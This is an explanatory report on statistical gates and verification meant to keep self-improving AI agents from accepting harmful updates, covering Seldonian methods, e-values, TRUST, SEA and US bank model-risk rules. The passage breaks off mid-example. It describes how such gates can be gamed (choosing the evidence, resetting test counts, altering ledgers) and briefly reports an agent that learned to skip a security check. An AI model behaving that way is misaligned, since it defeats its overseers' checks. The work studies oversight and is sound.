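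Earlier methods of this kind guarded only against a drop in the score they were designed to raise. A Seldonian algorithm can raise one score while limiting a separate harm, which is closer to what a regulator wants. For example, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95 per cent.

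### The insulin experiment

The same researchers also tested a Seldonian algorithm on a simulation of type 1 diabetes. People with it often use a bolus calculator to work out how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over time, while too much can cause confusion, coma or death within hours.

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a later tutorial based on a simpler simulator, gives a typical formula:

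dose = carbohydrate in the meal / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF

CR and CF are settings that a doctor usually adjusts for each patient. With CR at 10 and CF at 20, a person whose blood sugar is 180 and whose target is 108 would inject 6 + 3.6 = 9.6 units before eating 60 grams of carbohydrate. The algorithm has to find better settings from the patient's daily records without making low blood sugar more prevalent than it was under the original settings.

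Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials comparing their Seldonian algorithm with a standard one that also penalised low blood sugar but had no safety test. The standard algorithm often proposed settings that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

This is good evidence that a separate safety test can prevent harm that a penalty in the objective doesn't. By the rule of three, though, 200 clean trials show only that the failure rate is below about 1.5 per cent. The algorithm was also "quasi-Seldonian", meaning its confidence limits relied on convenient approximations. Thomas and colleagues did not intend it for clinical use.

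Another difficulty arose in the tutorial when the algorithm could choose a range of settings of any size. It shrank the range until only a few days of data fell inside. Penalising small ranges didn't fully solve the problem, so the developers fixed the size of the range. An agent that can choose which evidence counts can make weak evidence look strong, even without intending to deceive.

### From one decision to many

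The 2015 paper also proposed running the method repeatedly, with each improvement starting from the last. It stated that over k rounds, the chance of admitting a bad policy was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ at 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

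Checking results repeatedly can also make a single test unreliable. Confidence limits like the one above assume that the developer chose the number of tasks in advance. If the developer instead checks after every task and stops as soon as the results are favourable, random variation will eventually make many useless updates appear to pass.

An e-value avoids this second problem. Here it measures the evidence against the hypothesis that an update is no improvement. Formally, it is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

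One way to construct an e-value is to imagine betting on the new version, starting with £1. For each test task, let X be the new version's score minus the old version's score, which lies between −1 and 1. If the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the money each time, the amount after n tasks is

E = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λXₙ)

When λ is 0.5, a clear win multiplies the money by 1.5, a clear loss halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the new version is no better on average, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected amount never rises above £1.

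The gate accepts the update when E reaches 1/α, where α is the error probability it allows. For α = 0.05, the threshold is £20. If the update is no improvement, the expected amount of money is at most £1. A probability above 0.05 of reaching £20 would push the expected amount above £1, so the gate accepts such an update with probability at most 0.05.

The argument still works if the developer checks after every task. A gambler who plans to leave as soon as she has £20 is still making fair or unfavourable bets, so on average she leaves with no more than her original £1. Ville's inequality is the general form of this result. In the example, eight clear wins in a row are enough for acceptance, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. If the new version loses once, it needs ten wins.

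### Error budgets

E-values make it safe to keep checking one update, but a long series of updates also needs an error budget. A developer sets a total budget δ and gives the kth test a share αₖ, with the shares adding up to at most δ. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within δ even if each update depends on the results of earlier tests.

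With a total budget of 0.05, an agent that will face only one test can spend the whole budget on it and needs an e-value of 20. If nobody knows how many tests there will be, the shares have to shrink quickly enough for an endless series to stay within the budget. An inverse-square schedule does this by setting

αₖ = 6δ / (π²k²)

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the shares add up to δ. The tenth test gets a share of about 0.0003, so it needs an e-value of about 3,300. Other schedules would set different e-value thresholds for the tests.

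| Schedule for a total budget of 0.05 | E-value needed, 1st test | 10th test | 100th test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-square, no limit on tests | 33 | 3,290 | 329,000 |
| δ / [k(k + 1)], no limit on tests | 40 | 2,200 | 202,000 |
| Equal shares, at most 100 tests | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

These thresholds are easier to reach than they look, because each clear win multiplies the accumulated evidence. With λ at 0.5, eight clear wins in a row are enough to reach a threshold of 20, and 20 wins in a row are enough to reach 3,290. But a small improvement also produces many losses and ties, and the higher threshold can then require far more test tasks.

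### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, used these tools to build a gate for systems that improve themselves. The original Gödel machine required a proof that each rewrite was worthwhile. The statistical version instead requires evidence that the update raises a chosen score, and it works as follows:

1. The system proposes updates and may screen them on development data.
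2. It selects one and freezes the candidate, the current version, the score and the test method.
3. The gate opens a numbered test and sets aside αₖ from the budget before seeing any results.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh evidence and installs the candidate only if the candidate passes.
5. It records the result and the budget spent, even if the candidate failed or something interrupted the test.

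The system must not be able to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. Restarting the software must not reset the count of tests, or an agent could get unlimited attempts at the first and easiest threshold.

If each test is valid and the error probabilities allotted to the tests add up to at most δ, the probability of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the average score never falls, as long as the score and the distribution of tasks stay the same. This prevents small losses in that average from adding up, even though each version is compared only with its predecessor, but it doesn't prevent other aspects of behaviour from drifting.

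The first experiment in the revised 2026 version used a program that estimates integrals. The system could change how many intervals the program used, and its score was the share of 36 test functions that it solved accurately enough. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. When the system accepted any update that did better on eight quick comparisons, 76.5 per cent of runs included at least one update that was not an improvement, compared with none under the statistical gate. The gate also raised the average final score from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but it needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons.

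In the same experiment, testing each update at the 5 per cent level, without an overall error budget, also produced no errors and used slightly fewer resources. When Wu and colleagues required a more accurate answer, even the quick comparisons made no errors, so the gate used extra resources without preventing any. The benefit of a strict gate therefore depends on how often plausible but bad updates arise.

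In a simulation with artificial updates, an overall budget cut the share of runs with an error from 3.35–3.95 per cent to 0.15–0.20 per cent, but nearly all the errors it prevented were updates that made no difference. The budget also blocked useful updates, which lowered the final score in all four versions of the simulation. When the largest available improvement was small, runs accepted about 0.3 useful updates on average with the budget and 1.3 without it.

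A separate calculation shows that good updates become harder to accept in later tests. At the 5 per cent level, a small but real improvement had a 28.7 per cent chance of passing within 512 comparisons. By the tenth test under a budget of 0.05, its chance was 4.6 per cent. Even the best possible test could have raised this only to 14.6 per cent, so a better test alone would not have solved the problem.

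Wu and colleagues also proved that a gate with a fixed lifetime budget will accept only finitely many updates if there is a formal limit on how much evidence each test can gather. An institution could start a new budget of 0.05 every year, but after ten years the guaranteed limit on the chance of any wrong acceptance would be 50 per cent. It would be better to agree at the start how long the approval lasts and how many tests it allows.

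The most realistic experiment used an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. The system continued training with different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. Each test used 25,000 randomly drawn comparisons. The first selected update was right and the old version wrong in 3,941 comparisons, while the reverse was true in 954. The gate accepted the update, and accuracy on separate audit images rose from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent.

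The second update had looked 0.43 points better during development. In the test it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. On the audit images it was 0.04 points better than the installed version, so the gate may have rejected a tiny improvement. These two decisions show that the procedure works on a real learning system, but they can't establish its long-run error rate.

The revised version also withdraws certified status from several of the original learning results. In one image-recognition experiment, the update appeared to gain an average of 2.35 points over 25 training runs, but one calculated lower limit was about −80 points, so the positive average did not certify an improvement.

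Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Feng, Emerson and Simon studied statistical approval of updates to medical software in 2021. That study examined "bio-creep", in which a device gets worse through a series of updates that each look acceptable, and found that approval becomes harder as the error budget runs down. SEA, a self-evolving agent released in July 2026, builds on the statistical Gödel machine's gate.

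### TRUST and the false evolution rate

A developer who finds a lifetime limit on any error too strict could limit the proportion of errors instead. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) takes this approach with a gate called TRUST, meant for agents that change their harness but not the language model's weights.

The baseline was a greedy gate, which accepts any update that scores higher on the test tasks. In one example, a coding agent changed its rule for when to stop working. On 40 problems, the new version did better on four, worse on two and the same on 34. Its average score rose from 60.5 to 64.5 per cent, so the greedy gate accepted it, but performance on separate problems fell. The e-value, calculated as in the earlier betting example, would have been about 1.1, well short of 20.

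TRUST controls the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of accepted updates that reduce the true score by at least a tolerated loss ε. A run that accepts no updates has a rate of zero. The developer sets a limit q on the rate. In the main experiments, q was 0.30 and ε was 0.10, so TRUST guaranteed that on average no more than 30 per cent of accepted updates would lower the true score by 10 points or more.

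The tolerated loss resembles the 10-point margin in the Fibresolve test. TRUST tests whether an update is more than 10 points worse, or exactly 10, instead of testing whether it is better. To do this, it converts the score difference D into Y = (1 + D)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. A 10-point loss corresponds to an average Y of 0.45. For a fraction η of the money at stake, each task multiplies the evidence by

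1 + η(Y − u)/u

where u is 0.45 for a task that the gate has not used before. With η at 0.5, a clear win multiplies the evidence by 1.61 and a clear loss by 0.5. A tie multiplies it by 1.06, because a version that equals the old one isn't 10 points worse.

As with Fibresolve's 300 patients, reusing test tasks can favour updates that suit those tasks and little else. TRUST therefore raises u by a correction β multiplied by the probability that the gate has already used the next task. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.01. When every task is a repeat, the tests must show that an update's loss is smaller than 8 points instead of 10.

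This correction matters because the gate reused tasks. It drew up to 40 a round from a pool of 200, so ten rounds of 40 would have used almost 90 per cent of the pool. The guarantee assumes that β is large enough to cover the resulting bias, but Gao and colleagues give no method for measuring how large that is. In one setting, the observed share of non-improving updates fell from 23.3 per cent with no correction to zero with β at 0.03.

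### How TRUST spends its budget

TRUST's budget works differently from the schedules above, because accepting an update can make the next test easier. Let Bₜ be the budget left before round t, ρₜ the fraction to spend, and R the number of updates accepted so far. Unless a preset maximum applies, the error level for the test is

αₜ = ρₜBₜ(R + 1)

and the gate deducts αₜ/(R + 1) from the budget.

If a budget of 0.30 is divided equally over 30 rounds, each round gets 0.01. The first test has an error level of 0.01 and needs an e-value of 100. After four acceptances, the level is 0.05 and the next test needs an e-value of only 20. This is reasonable if the aim is to limit the proportion of accepted updates that are bad, since one bad update out of five is a smaller share than one out of one.

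A bad update accepted in round t adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final proportion of bad updates among those accepted, because the run has at least R + 1 acceptances by then. The gate accepts a bad update with probability at most αₜ, so the expected addition is at most αₜ/(R + 1), which is the amount the gate deducts. The deductions total at most q, so the expected final proportion is also at most q.

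A language model helps set ρₜ by reading the proposed update and the history of earlier ones, and it can assign more of the budget to a promising update. The guarantee holds even if the model misjudges an update, because the gate sets the error level before the test starts and never exceeds the total budget. A misjudgement can still waste the budget and cause the gate to reject useful updates.

### What TRUST achieved

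Gao and colleagues tested the gates on three sets of tasks: questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, reading problems that involve calculation, and programming. They used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. For each of the six combinations of task set and model, they ran every gate five times, for 30 rounds each time, and measured the results on 300 separate tasks. The agents could edit their reasoning rules, memory, workflow and how they selected information.

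The table gives averages over the six combinations. PACE is a gate that limits the error on each update separately. The last two rows are versions of the statistical Gödel machine.

| Gate | Final gain, percentage points | Accepted updates that were not improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% |
| Gödel machine, Hoeffding limit | 2.8 | 0% |
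| Gödel machine, Bernstein limit | 0 | 0% |

TRUST reduced the share of inferior updates from 45.59 to 2.78 per cent while gaining slightly more than the greedy gate. This share includes updates that made no difference, so it is a stricter measure than the rate in the guarantee. The largest drop in score during a run fell, on average, from about 5 points to 0.05. The greedy gate still finished ahead in two of the six combinations.

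The 2.78 per cent is less precise than it looks, because the reported averages and standard errors imply that all the non-improving updates came from two of TRUST's 30 runs. They made up half the accepted updates in one run and a third in the other. The researchers also planted weaknesses in the starting agents, which gave every gate some large and obvious improvements to detect. Updates to an agent that its developers have already tuned would probably bring smaller gains, which are harder to distinguish from noise.

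The comparison with the statistical Gödel machine also needs care, because Gao and colleagues used versions based on confidence limits, not the e-values in the revised paper. With 40 tasks, the Hoeffding version needed a measured gain of about 32 points to pass even its first test. Together, the two versions accepted only three updates. A gate that accepts so few updates can have a perfect safety record while leaving the agent almost unable to improve.

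TRUST's guarantee limits the proportion of accepted updates that lose 10 points or more, but it does not rule out a single disastrous update. A limit of 30 per cent allows an average of three such losses in every ten accepted updates, and a loss of 60 points counts the same as a loss of 11. A hospital might accept that limit for software that summarises meeting notes, but probably not for software that sets drug doses.

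Losses of less than 10 points don't count as false evolutions, and they can add up because TRUST compares each update only with the version in use. They didn't build up in the experiments, where the average largest drop was at most 0.27 points in any combination. A regulator could guard against accumulated losses with a fixed floor, as in the Fibresolve test.

### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues handle repeated updates without an error budget. Their Two-Gate rule requires a minimum improvement on held-out data and caps capacity. The rule therefore limits in advance which versions the agent could ever become, so one test can cover them all.

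They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which a family of models can reproduce every possible set of yes-or-no answers. For example, a model might answer "yes" when a polynomial is above zero. Polynomials of degree 99 can match any answers to 100 different inputs, even random ones, so a perfect score on 100 cases would be no evidence of how well the model will do on new cases. An agent that keeps raising the degree to fit its data better will eventually reach this point.

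Wang and colleagues proved that the models an agent can reach remain learnable under every data distribution if and only if their combined capacity has a finite limit. Learnable means that enough data will reliably lead to a model close to the best one available. The theorem concerns the worst case, and they acknowledge that very large models often do much better in practice, but an agent that can expand without limit has no general guarantee of doing so.

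The cap on capacity has to apply to all the versions an agent could reach, taken together. A version that contains only one fixed model has zero capacity, but an agent that can choose among infinitely many such versions can fit any data.

Let ε be the largest difference between measured and true error across the whole capped family. An update passes only if

new measured error ≤ old measured error − (2ε + τ)

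where τ is the required improvement. The measured errors of the two versions can each be wrong by ε, so subtracting 2ε leaves a true improvement of at least τ. If ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, an update has to reduce the measured error by 5 percentage points.

Because ε covers the whole family at once, the developer can reuse the same held-out data for any number of updates without weakening the guarantee. The developer must choose the family and thresholds before looking at that data. The rule also limits the number of accepted updates. If an agent starts with a 30 per cent error, the best model in the family has a 10 per cent error and each accepted update lowers the error by at least one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 updates.

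The rule requires a lot of data. The value of ε is roughly proportional to √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where K is the capacity cap and n is the number of held-out cases. Ignoring the constant factor, a cap of 100 and an error probability of 0.05 would require about 260,000 cases to bring ε down to 0.02. Large neural networks have far greater capacity, so they would need far more cases. Wang and colleagues also leave open how to calculate a useful capacity limit for an agent that changes several parts of itself at once. The rule is therefore easier to apply to a small, well-defined model than to an agent that writes its own tools.

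### The tasks and the score

All these gates need test tasks that represent the agent's future work. The ImageNet certificates, for example, apply to a fixed pool of 49,968 images, and more samples from that pool can't show how the classifier handles photographs from a different camera. An agent's own improvements may also change its work. If a hospital starts sending a better agent more complicated cases, last year's test tasks no longer represent what it does, and the statistical guarantee doesn't cover the new cases.

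The gates also need scores with fixed limits, so that no single task can outweigh all the others. Such limits suit exam questions but are awkward for money. Suppose an update to a payments agent saves £1 on every task but loses £1 million on one task in 10,000. On average, the update loses £99 per task. If the score caps any loss at £1,000, the rare loss appears to cost an average of only 10 pence per task, and the update looks like an improvement. Wu and colleagues warn that a certificate for a capped score doesn't apply to the uncapped score.

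The score must also measure safety. In the experiment on Hyperagents, the agent learned a standing instruction to skip a security check. If the score had counted only whether programs worked, any of these gates could have accepted that instruction as an improvement. A separate measure of harm, like the one in the insulin experiment, could help the gate detect it if the test tasks included cases where the missing check mattered.

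An error budget also raises the number of cases needed to rule out rare harms. By the rule of three, about 30,000 cases without a serious error are needed to show that an update causes one in fewer than one case in 10,000. For the tenth update under the inverse-square schedule, the number rises to about 81,000.

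## A bank's self-evolving agent and the rules that leave it out

In July 2026 a researcher at JPMorgan Chase published a design for an agent that changes itself through statistical gates and logs the decisions in a ledger. US banking agencies don't prohibit such an agent, but their guidance on models excludes it, so a bank using one would have no agreed way to show that it had managed the risk.

### How supervisors treat a bank's models

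Banks use models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. A bank doesn't need a supervisor's permission to use most of these models. Its own staff validate the model, and examiners may later review how well they did it. So the people who can refuse a self-modifying agent usually work for the bank.

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the current principles on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve calls the document SR 26-2, and the OCC, which supervises national banks, calls it Bulletin 2026-13. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that the new guidance should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

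The agencies' text, published as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. Reviewers examine the model's design and the evidence behind it, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The bank then monitors the model as the bank's products, customers and markets change. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, but it should consider limiting that use or monitoring the model more closely.

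The agencies also describe "effective challenge", which means critical review by objective experts. These reviewers need to be independent of the developers and senior enough to get a model changed.

The agencies say less about change control. They note that the timing of validation depends partly on how often and how much a model changes, and that a bank should consider further analysis before using a model for a new purpose. They set no procedure for approving a modified model, so each bank has to decide which changes need a fresh validation.

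The guidance is not binding. Failure to follow it won't by itself bring supervisory criticism, but the agencies can still act against violations of law, or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

### What the exclusion means

A footnote in SR 26-2 describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and puts them outside the guidance. It adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. A bank may therefore use an agent and remains responsible for it, but the agencies haven't described what good validation would involve.

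The guidance can cover one part of a product and leave out another. It covers a conventional fraud model that a bank retrains every night, but not a language-model agent that reads the model's alerts and rewrites its own instructions. It also leaves out a simple rule that blocks transfers above a daily limit, although this is the kind of monitor that could most reliably restrain the agent. The agencies don't count a deterministic rule as a model if it has no statistical or financial theory behind it.

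Two opinion articles in American Banker have warned banks against reading the exclusion as permission to do nothing. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicted that examiners would still ask how a bank tests, monitors and challenges its agents. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) argued that validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" for systems whose behaviour evolves afterwards. A bound on how far an agent's behaviour can change would answer that argument, because the bank's earlier validation would still apply after the agent changed.

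The OCC (2026) announced in April that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. They do not appear to have issued it by early December. The Federal Reserve's November notice, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), concerns a separate consultation.

Meanwhile, examiners have begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report that PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed in June. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that an umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, had published questions and risk tiers for examiners. State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agents out, according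 to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the federal government's new term for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. A basic rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A bank may document what an agent is allowed to do before deployment and again after a material change, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's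 *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

The OCC lists credit decisions, payments, fraud detection, customer service and market activities among the areas where banks use AI. The list doesn't distinguish drafting assistants from agents that can move money, so it shows little about how much authority banks now give agents.

### SEA's four layers

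*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents the JPMorgan design, called SEA. Sengupta works on the bank's LLM Suite team, but according to a disclaimer, the paper is not a product of the bank's research department, and the bank does not vouch for its accuracy. The reported tests involve repairing software, a very different task from handling customers' money.

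SEA has four layers:

- The base model is a large language model whose weights stay frozen.
- The steering adapter picks one of a short list of strategy instructions, such as making the smallest possible edit, and adds it to the prompt.
- The harness, which includes limits on how many steps the agent may take, can change. Each structural edit creates a new version.
- The controllers sit outside the agent. They adjust the adapter, test changes to the harness and issue a certificate for every round.

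The adapter keeps a score for each instruction and converts the scores into probabilities. With three instructions and equal scores, it picks each one a third of the time. If a controller raises the first score by 1, the probability of the first instruction becomes e/(e + 2), or about 58 per cent, and the other two fall to about 21 per cent each.

This restriction would let a bank validate every possible state of the adapter in advance. Suppose the agent makes a serious error on 1, 2 and 4 tasks in 10,000 under the three instructions, respectively. By simple averaging, its average error rate can't exceed 4 in 10,000, however much updates change the adapter's scores, as long as the base model, the harness and the mix of tasks stay the same. This is probably the firmest limit on behaviour change that the design offers, but it doesn't cover edits to the harness.

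### When an update changes the data that judge it

Most statistical guarantees assume that an update doesn't influence the evidence used to judge it. A self-evolving agent breaks this assumption when it generates its own training data or writes its own tests. Sengupta points out that a theorem's conclusion may still be true when its assumptions fail, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

The same problem can arise in lending. Suppose an agent predicts what percentage of borrowers will default and sets interest rates to match. Higher rates make loans harder to repay, so the prediction affects the outcome. If the agent predicts θ per cent, let the actual default rate be

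2 + εθ per cent

where ε measures how strongly borrowers respond. The agent then retrains, and its next prediction equals the default rate it has just observed.

With ε at 0.5 and a first prediction of 2 per cent, the default rate is 3 per cent, then 3.5, then 3.75, and approaches 4 per cent. With ε at 1.2, the rate is 4.4 per cent, then 7.3, then 10.7, and keeps climbing.

Perdomo and colleagues studied such loops in 2020 under the name performative prediction. Write D(π) for the data that result from using policy π. Their theorem, as Sengupta reports it, first requires a limit on how far a change of policy can shift the data:

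W₁(D(π), D(π′)) ≤ ε‖π − π′‖

Here ‖π − π′‖ is the size of the policy change. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. Repeated retraining then settles down if

ε < γ/β

where γ is the least curvature of the loss function and β limits how quickly its slope can change. In the lending example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. Sengupta writes L for β/γ, which turns the condition into εL < 1. The theorem needs a bowl-shaped loss function, and there is little reason to expect one when an agent edits prompts and tools.

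A loop can also settle on a bad outcome. When ε is 0.5, the lending agent eventually predicts the default rate correctly, at 4 per cent, but its own interest rates cause half of those defaults.

SEA checks the condition without measuring whether it holds. One controller, meant to stop the agent from losing old skills, sets ε to 0.2 and L to 1 by default. Their product is 0.2, so the check passes whatever the agent does. Sengupta describes a way to estimate ε from trial changes but acknowledges that the estimate is not itself guaranteed and that the condition may not hold for large language models.

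The paper derives no new bounds. Sengupta takes each mathematical result from earlier work and conjectures, but does not prove, that their guarantees still hold in the closed loop.

### How the gate judges a harness edit

The controller for harness edits adapts the statistical Gödel machine's gate. It runs the current and proposed versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds, then calculates a lower confidence limit for the average gain. It subtracts a correction for the shift that the edit itself may cause, and accepts the edit if

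lower limit − ε × W₁ ≥ −0.02

Scores run from 0 to 1, and W₁ measures the distance between the two versions' scores. The decision to accept an edit depends on ε, which nobody has measured. For example, suppose the lower limit is 0.03 and W₁ is 0.4. With the default ε of 0.1, the left side is −0.01 and the edit passes. If the true ε were 0.2, the left side would be −0.05 and the edit should have failed.

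The tolerance of 0.02 also lets small losses add up, because the gate compares each candidate only with the version in use. After ten accepted edits, performance could be 20 percentage points lower, even if every test result was correct.

The gate divides an error budget of 0.05 among an unlimited series of tests. The kth test receives

δₖ = 0.05 / (3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1))

or about 0.031 for the first test and 0.00026 for the tenth. Sengupta found that the obvious version of this formula, with 2 in place of 3.39, would spend 1.69 times the budget. A developer who used it would claim a 5 per cent limit on error when the real limit was about 8.5 per cent.

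Under the default settings, the margin of error on the first test is at least √(2 ln(2/δ₁)/n) for n tasks. With 52 tasks, that is 40 percentage points. An edit with a measured gain of 5 points would need at least 1,700 tasks to pass, even before the correction for the shift. This gate could detect a large improvement in a small test, but most edits to a working agent would improve it much less.

### Results on 52 software tasks

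Sengupta tested SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix real bugs in published software. A fix counted only if it passed the project's tests and broke nothing that had worked before.

| Base model | Tasks solved, algorithms off | Tasks solved, full suite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 18 | 22 |
| Qwen | 24 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 34 |
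| GLM 5.2 | 24 | 28 |

Some of the improvement could have come from the software around the algorithms, so Sengupta also ran a control with that software on and the algorithms off. GPT-5.5 solved 29 tasks in the control and 34 with the full suite. The figure of 24 for GLM 5.2 already comes from such a control. The algorithms therefore account for gains of five tasks for GPT-5.5 and four for GLM 5.2, each based on single runs.

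Another run casts doubt on gains of this size. When Sengupta ran the harness editor alone with GPT-5.5, it accepted no edits, yet the agent solved 36 tasks, two more than with the full suite. Sengupta treats this as a lucky run of the control configuration. If so, two runs of the same agent differed by seven tasks, more than the gain credited to the suite. SEA can also submit a fix written by a version that the gate rejected, so luck may not fully explain the result. The evidence that the suite helps is therefore weak, although the results for all five models point in the same direction.

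According to the abstract, SEA's mechanisms also prevent regressions, meaning damage to software that already worked. The logs contain flagged regressions on four tasks with the full suite and three in the control, so these counts show no reduction.

The full suite didn't include the confidence-gated harness editor. A round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other controllers combined. Sengupta calls the editor the governance layer to deploy first, but the experiments include no example of an edit that passed its gate.

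### What an examiner could learn from the ledger

Each certificate identifies the controller and the round, and records the decision, the error budget spent so far and the relevant measurements. A more detailed log saves each decision as it happens, so the record is still usable after a crash.

For a bank examiner, such a ledger would be much better than a policy document. If a customer complained about a decision made in March, the examiner could see which version of the agent made it and what had changed since the last validation. The examiner could also recalculate the budget and look for missing or restarted tests. Sengupta used the logs similarly and found that accepted edits couldn't account for the 36 solved tasks.

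The logs can also show that a gate rejected a plausible change. SEA's proposed code edits often failed to apply, and the obvious fix was to strip out stray formatting marks. When SEA tried this on 34 failed edits, all of them still failed to apply, so the gate rejected a fix that a human engineer might well have installed.

All this assumes that the agent can't alter the ledger. Even if it can't, an examiner couldn't tell from "accept" alone which test a change had passed, because the controllers use different tests.

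The controller that guards against lost skills calculates an upper limit on the average loss across a few past tasks. By default it remembers four tasks, which is so few that the limit can't fall below about 0.68 even if the agent has lost nothing. The default threshold of 0.1 would therefore have blocked every update once those tasks were in place. Getting the limit that low would take at least 185 remembered tasks, even with no measured loss. Sengupta raised the threshold to 1.1 for the live runs, but the largest possible loss is 1, so a limit of 1.1 guarantees nothing. The controller would still block an update that made the agent forget all four tasks, because the limit would then be at least 1.68. If the agent completely forgot only one of them, the limit could be as low as 0.93 and the update could pass.

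Another controller learns which strategy instructions work best and checks whether its preferences have drifted from a reference. It installs each update unless it finds strong evidence of drift, so its error budget limits false alarms but not undetected drift. As the budget runs down, the controller needs stronger evidence to block an update, so the check becomes more lenient. In the software tests, the reference was a neutral starting point because Sengupta had no set of real human preferences to use.

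A third controller adjusts the adapter after every round with no accept-or-reject test. SEA still adds up the error budget used by all the controllers in each round. An examiner who saw a total below 0.05 couldn't conclude that the chance of a harmful update was below 5 per cent, because the total mixes the risk of accepting a bad change with the risk of blocking a good one.

The scores would need separate validation. During a task, SEA relies on tests that the agent writes from the description of the fault. It keeps a test only if the unrepaired software fails it, and Sengupta reserves the project's own tests for a final check that the agent can't influence. A bank would need a similar independent check, but the outcomes it cares about can take a long time to appear. A borrower may default two years after the agent approved the loan, and the agent could have changed hundreds of times by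 then.

The ledger would therefore help with documentation and monitoring, but it couldn't replace effective challenge. People independent of the developers would still have to judge whether the thresholds and the assumed value of ε are reasonable, and whether the score captures harm to customers. Rare failures would need separate evidence, because 52 tasks without a serious error would show only that the rate of such errors is below about 6 per cent.

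A bank could make that work more manageable by deciding in advance which changes count as material, much as a device maker does in an FDA change plan. Changes to the adapter could go ahead without review once the bank has validated every instruction on the list. Edits to the harness could require a test against the last validated version, and any new tool or permission could require full revalidation. No agency has endorsed such a scheme for agents, but a bank's risk committee could adopt it without an agency's approval.

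## Proofs about a network's weights

The statistical gates in the last two sections test an updated model on a sample of cases. For some small neural networks, software can instead prove that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a given range. Changing the weights invalidates the proof, but a developer can often reuse much of it, or prove once that a whole region of weights is acceptable and let the weights change freely within it. This works for networks that steer a simple vehicle. With a language model, the harder problem is stating a limit on harmful behaviour that a proof could use.

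### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and advises one of them to hold its course or turn. An early version looked up its advice in a table that needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified avionics hardware. Its developers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, and together these took up less than 3 megabytes.

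Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Each of the 45 networks covers a different combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Because a network's inputs vary continuously, any number of simulations leaves infinitely many cases untested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that could cover all these cases.

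### How the solver splits cases

Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 ReLU units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. If a solver fixes whether the total is positive, the unit's output becomes a simple linear function of its inputs. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of positive and non-positive totals, so a solver can't try them all.

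A network with two units shows how the splitting works. Let the input x lie between −1 and 2, and let the output be

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1. The solver splits the problem according to which units are active:

- If x is at least 1, both units are active and y = x − (x − 1) = 1.
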